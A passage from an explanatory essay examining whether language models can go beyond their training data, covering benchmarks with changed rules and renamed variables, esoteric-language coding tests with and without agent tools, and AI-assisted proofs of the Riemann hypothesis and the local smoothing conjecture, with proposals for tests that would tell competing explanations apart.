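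### Changed rules and unfamiliar names

Another way to make a question new is to change a familiar rule, for example by telling the model to assume that a week has eight days. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models with 7 and 3 billion parameters scored 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary questions, but only 41.2% and 36.0% on questions with premises that contradicted known facts. The drop is large, but the paper's conclusion that models "consistently default" to memorised knowledge is too strong, because the larger model still answered 41.2% of these questions correctly.

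Current models are much better at working out rules they haven't seen. The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles meant to be new to whoever takes them. In the first two versions, the model sees a few examples of a pattern and has to apply it to another case. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second in July. It scored only 30.2% on the third, the highest score at the time, where models have to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The three percentages aren't directly comparable, and developers have had years to prepare for the first format but much less time for the third. Models may therefore find new rules easier to handle in a known format than in a new one.

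In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) changed only the variable names in questions about cause and effect, replacing words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂. A typical question gives the chance that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. On questions about what would happen if someone changed one of the variables, the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models lost nearly two thirds of their advantage over guessing.

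Nine larger open models dropped by 6.7 points on average, so size alone didn't prevent the drop. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, dropped by only 3.2 points, although about 20% of its responses contained no usable answer. All the other models had to answer yes or no immediately.

The small models seem to have relied partly on associations learned in training. When placeholders replaced the real terms, their accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, subjects on which the training data contain strong causal claims. Accuracy barely changed on questions that already used made-up words. Yu and Zhou treat this as confirmation, but on those questions the models were already near chance or gave nearly the same answer every time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

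Some of the drop also comes from faults in the rewritten questions. In one of the paper's examples, freckles become X₃ in the statement of the probabilities but X₂ in the final question, so the correct answer no longer follows. In another, "drink coffee" is left unchanged while "drinking coffee" becomes "X₂ coffee". The much larger drops on two other tests, of up to about 30 points, are even harder to interpret because the researchers replaced every noun in questions about everyday situations, which removes information that anyone would need to answer them.

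Small models' causal answers therefore probably do depend on familiar names, but the size of the effect is uncertain and varies with the prompt. Given five example questions with answers, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% right with placeholders, more than the 64.0% it got on the original wording without examples. Yu and Zhou did not test the leading commercial models.

### Rare programming languages, with and without tools

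Scores changed most during 2026 on programming languages that almost nobody uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The code-sharing site GitHub has 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace.

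Top models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the rare programming languages, no model solved more than about 11% of them, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts to correct each program. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The problems were familiar, and only the form of the program was new. Unfamiliar structure also hurt performance more than unfamiliar behaviour in Voigt and colleagues' small models.

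Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the languages but let them work as agents. An agent could edit files, run programs as often as it liked and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, now solved 99.7% on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. These are the results for Brainfuck:

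| Conditions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% | not tested |
| Up to five attempts with error messages | 6.2% | not tested |
| Agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% | 34% |
| Agent, free to choose its method | 98.8% | 80% |

GPT-5.4 went from 2.5% to 98.8% without new training data. It mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing the Brainfuck itself. Opus did the same. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python lets a model name each memory cell and reuse pieces that work, so it doesn't have to keep track of every position itself as it would when writing Brainfuck.

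The agents had turned an unfamiliar task into one that pretraining covers very well. JavaScript and Rust, which are also common languages, worked nearly as well as Python for this. When the researchers forbade translation, GPT-5.4 still solved 36% of the problems, so being able to run and correct its programs probably helped a lot too.

Describing the method to weaker models was not enough for them to do the same. With written advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. With a small library of Python code for generating Brainfuck, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. The same library raised Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Not every system gained much from tools, either. In March 2026, the EsoLang-Bench website listed 13.8% as the best agent's score on Brainfuck.

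How often a programming language appears in the training corpus may predict what a model can write in one attempt, but it is a poor predictor of what an agent can do with an interpreter. Whitespace is much rarer than Brainfuck, and no model solved any Whitespace problems without tools, but three of the six agents solved all of them.

### Proofs of two open problems

Open mathematical problems are the best examples of questions that no training document answers, because mathematicians would almost certainly know if a correct proof existed. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

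On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Earlier, in the summer, Anthropic had asked Claude to try the problem, and Claude didn't find a proof but did find a new result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then studied how this result related to earlier work.

The full proof took months of repeated work with an expert guiding the model, according to *Quanta Magazine* reporting summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge has described steering the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nobody has published a full account of which ideas came from whom.

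Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A computer check can still mislead if the code proves a slightly different statement or assumes something it shouldn't. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) used two independent tools to compare the theorem with a standard version of the hypothesis that experts had already examined. They also ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, and certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

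The month before, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and which mathematicians had been working on since 1991. By OpenAI's account, the models found the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day. Less is known about the guidance they received. Torres's summary says that most of the 377 results OpenAI released that month came from a single prompt, which suggests much less human steering than in the Riemann case. But that may not be true of this proof, and one prompt can start a very long search.

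### Whether the proofs go beyond the training data

These proofs refute the claim that a language model can only reproduce answers from its training data. Some people draw much broader conclusions. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps their hardest kind of thinking. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named this problem in advance as a test, so its solution is harder to dismiss as AI companies picking famous problems that happen to be easy for AI. He expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test".

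A model could produce a new proof by combining steps that are each well covered in its training data, as long as something reliable catches the mistakes. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate results, and a model proves each one correctly half the time. The model has almost no chance of getting them all right on the first try, but if it can check each result and retry the ones that fail, it needs only about 2,000 attempts on average. This assumes that it already knows which 1,000 results to prove, and working that out may be the hardest part.

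Some direct evidence suggests that the Riemann proof uses a lot of familiar material. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates that follow from theorems in the literature. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements and relies on the Lean code for the rest of its proof. If the Riemann proof contains a radically new idea, it is probably in the argument for that inequality.

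But saying that a proof combines known steps explains little unless we say how large the steps are. Every Lean proof applies a small set of logical rules, so at that level every proof combines known steps. Number theorists had access to most of the same literature for years without finding this proof, so choosing the right results and fitting them together was very difficult, and no document showed how to do it.

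*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, January 2026) helps make the distinction more precise. It grants that language models are good at finding patterns and are quickly getting better at deduction, but argues that they have no mechanism for inventing new explanations. Its main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with few observations to learn from. The proofs don't settle whether Zahavy is right, because in both cases mathematicians had already stated the conjecture and the axioms. Still, a long proof usually needs new definitions and intermediate claims that nobody has asked for. If Claude came up with important ones itself, that would be hard to reconcile with a strict version of Zahavy's view.

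On current evidence, I give more weight to the explanation based on familiar steps, at least for why mathematics came first. It fits how agents handled Brainfuck, and Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory of discovery also depends on known facts making some untested statements more likely than others. Number theory has a very large literature, and Lean can be used to check each attempt conclusively. But a model relying on familiar steps could still do something we would call highly original in a person.

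### What would tell the two explanations apart

Mathematicians could look for steps in the Riemann proof that have no close precedent. This would have been hopeless with the original 17 million lines, but a shortened version of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it. His guide lists the published results that the proof uses. For a fair test, experts would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a close precedent, since almost any idea looks like an older one in hindsight. They would also need records of the work with Claude to see which of the new steps came from Alpöge.

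A more direct test would be to train two strong models on corpora that differ only in whether they include the papers from one branch of mathematics, then ask both to prove results in that branch, using the same checker. If the model without the papers failed completely, that would suggest that the steps had to be in the corpus. If it rebuilt the missing theory, that would be strong evidence against the idea that models only combine covered steps. Researchers could run a similar test on later theorems with a model trained on text up to a certain date, but talkie, one such model, is still far too weak, and later documents that leaked into the training data could spoil the result.

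The two explanations also make different predictions about fields that lack either training data or a fast, reliable way to check answers. For example, Lean could check proofs in a newly invented axiom system that has no literature. A model that depends on well-covered steps should manage short proofs there but struggle with deep ones, even with many attempts. In a field with a large literature but slow or unreliable tests, such as much of medicine, the same model should produce many plausible ideas but have trouble identifying the right ones. Strong results in both kinds of field, without expert guidance, would be much better evidence that a model can go beyond its training data than another proof in number theory.
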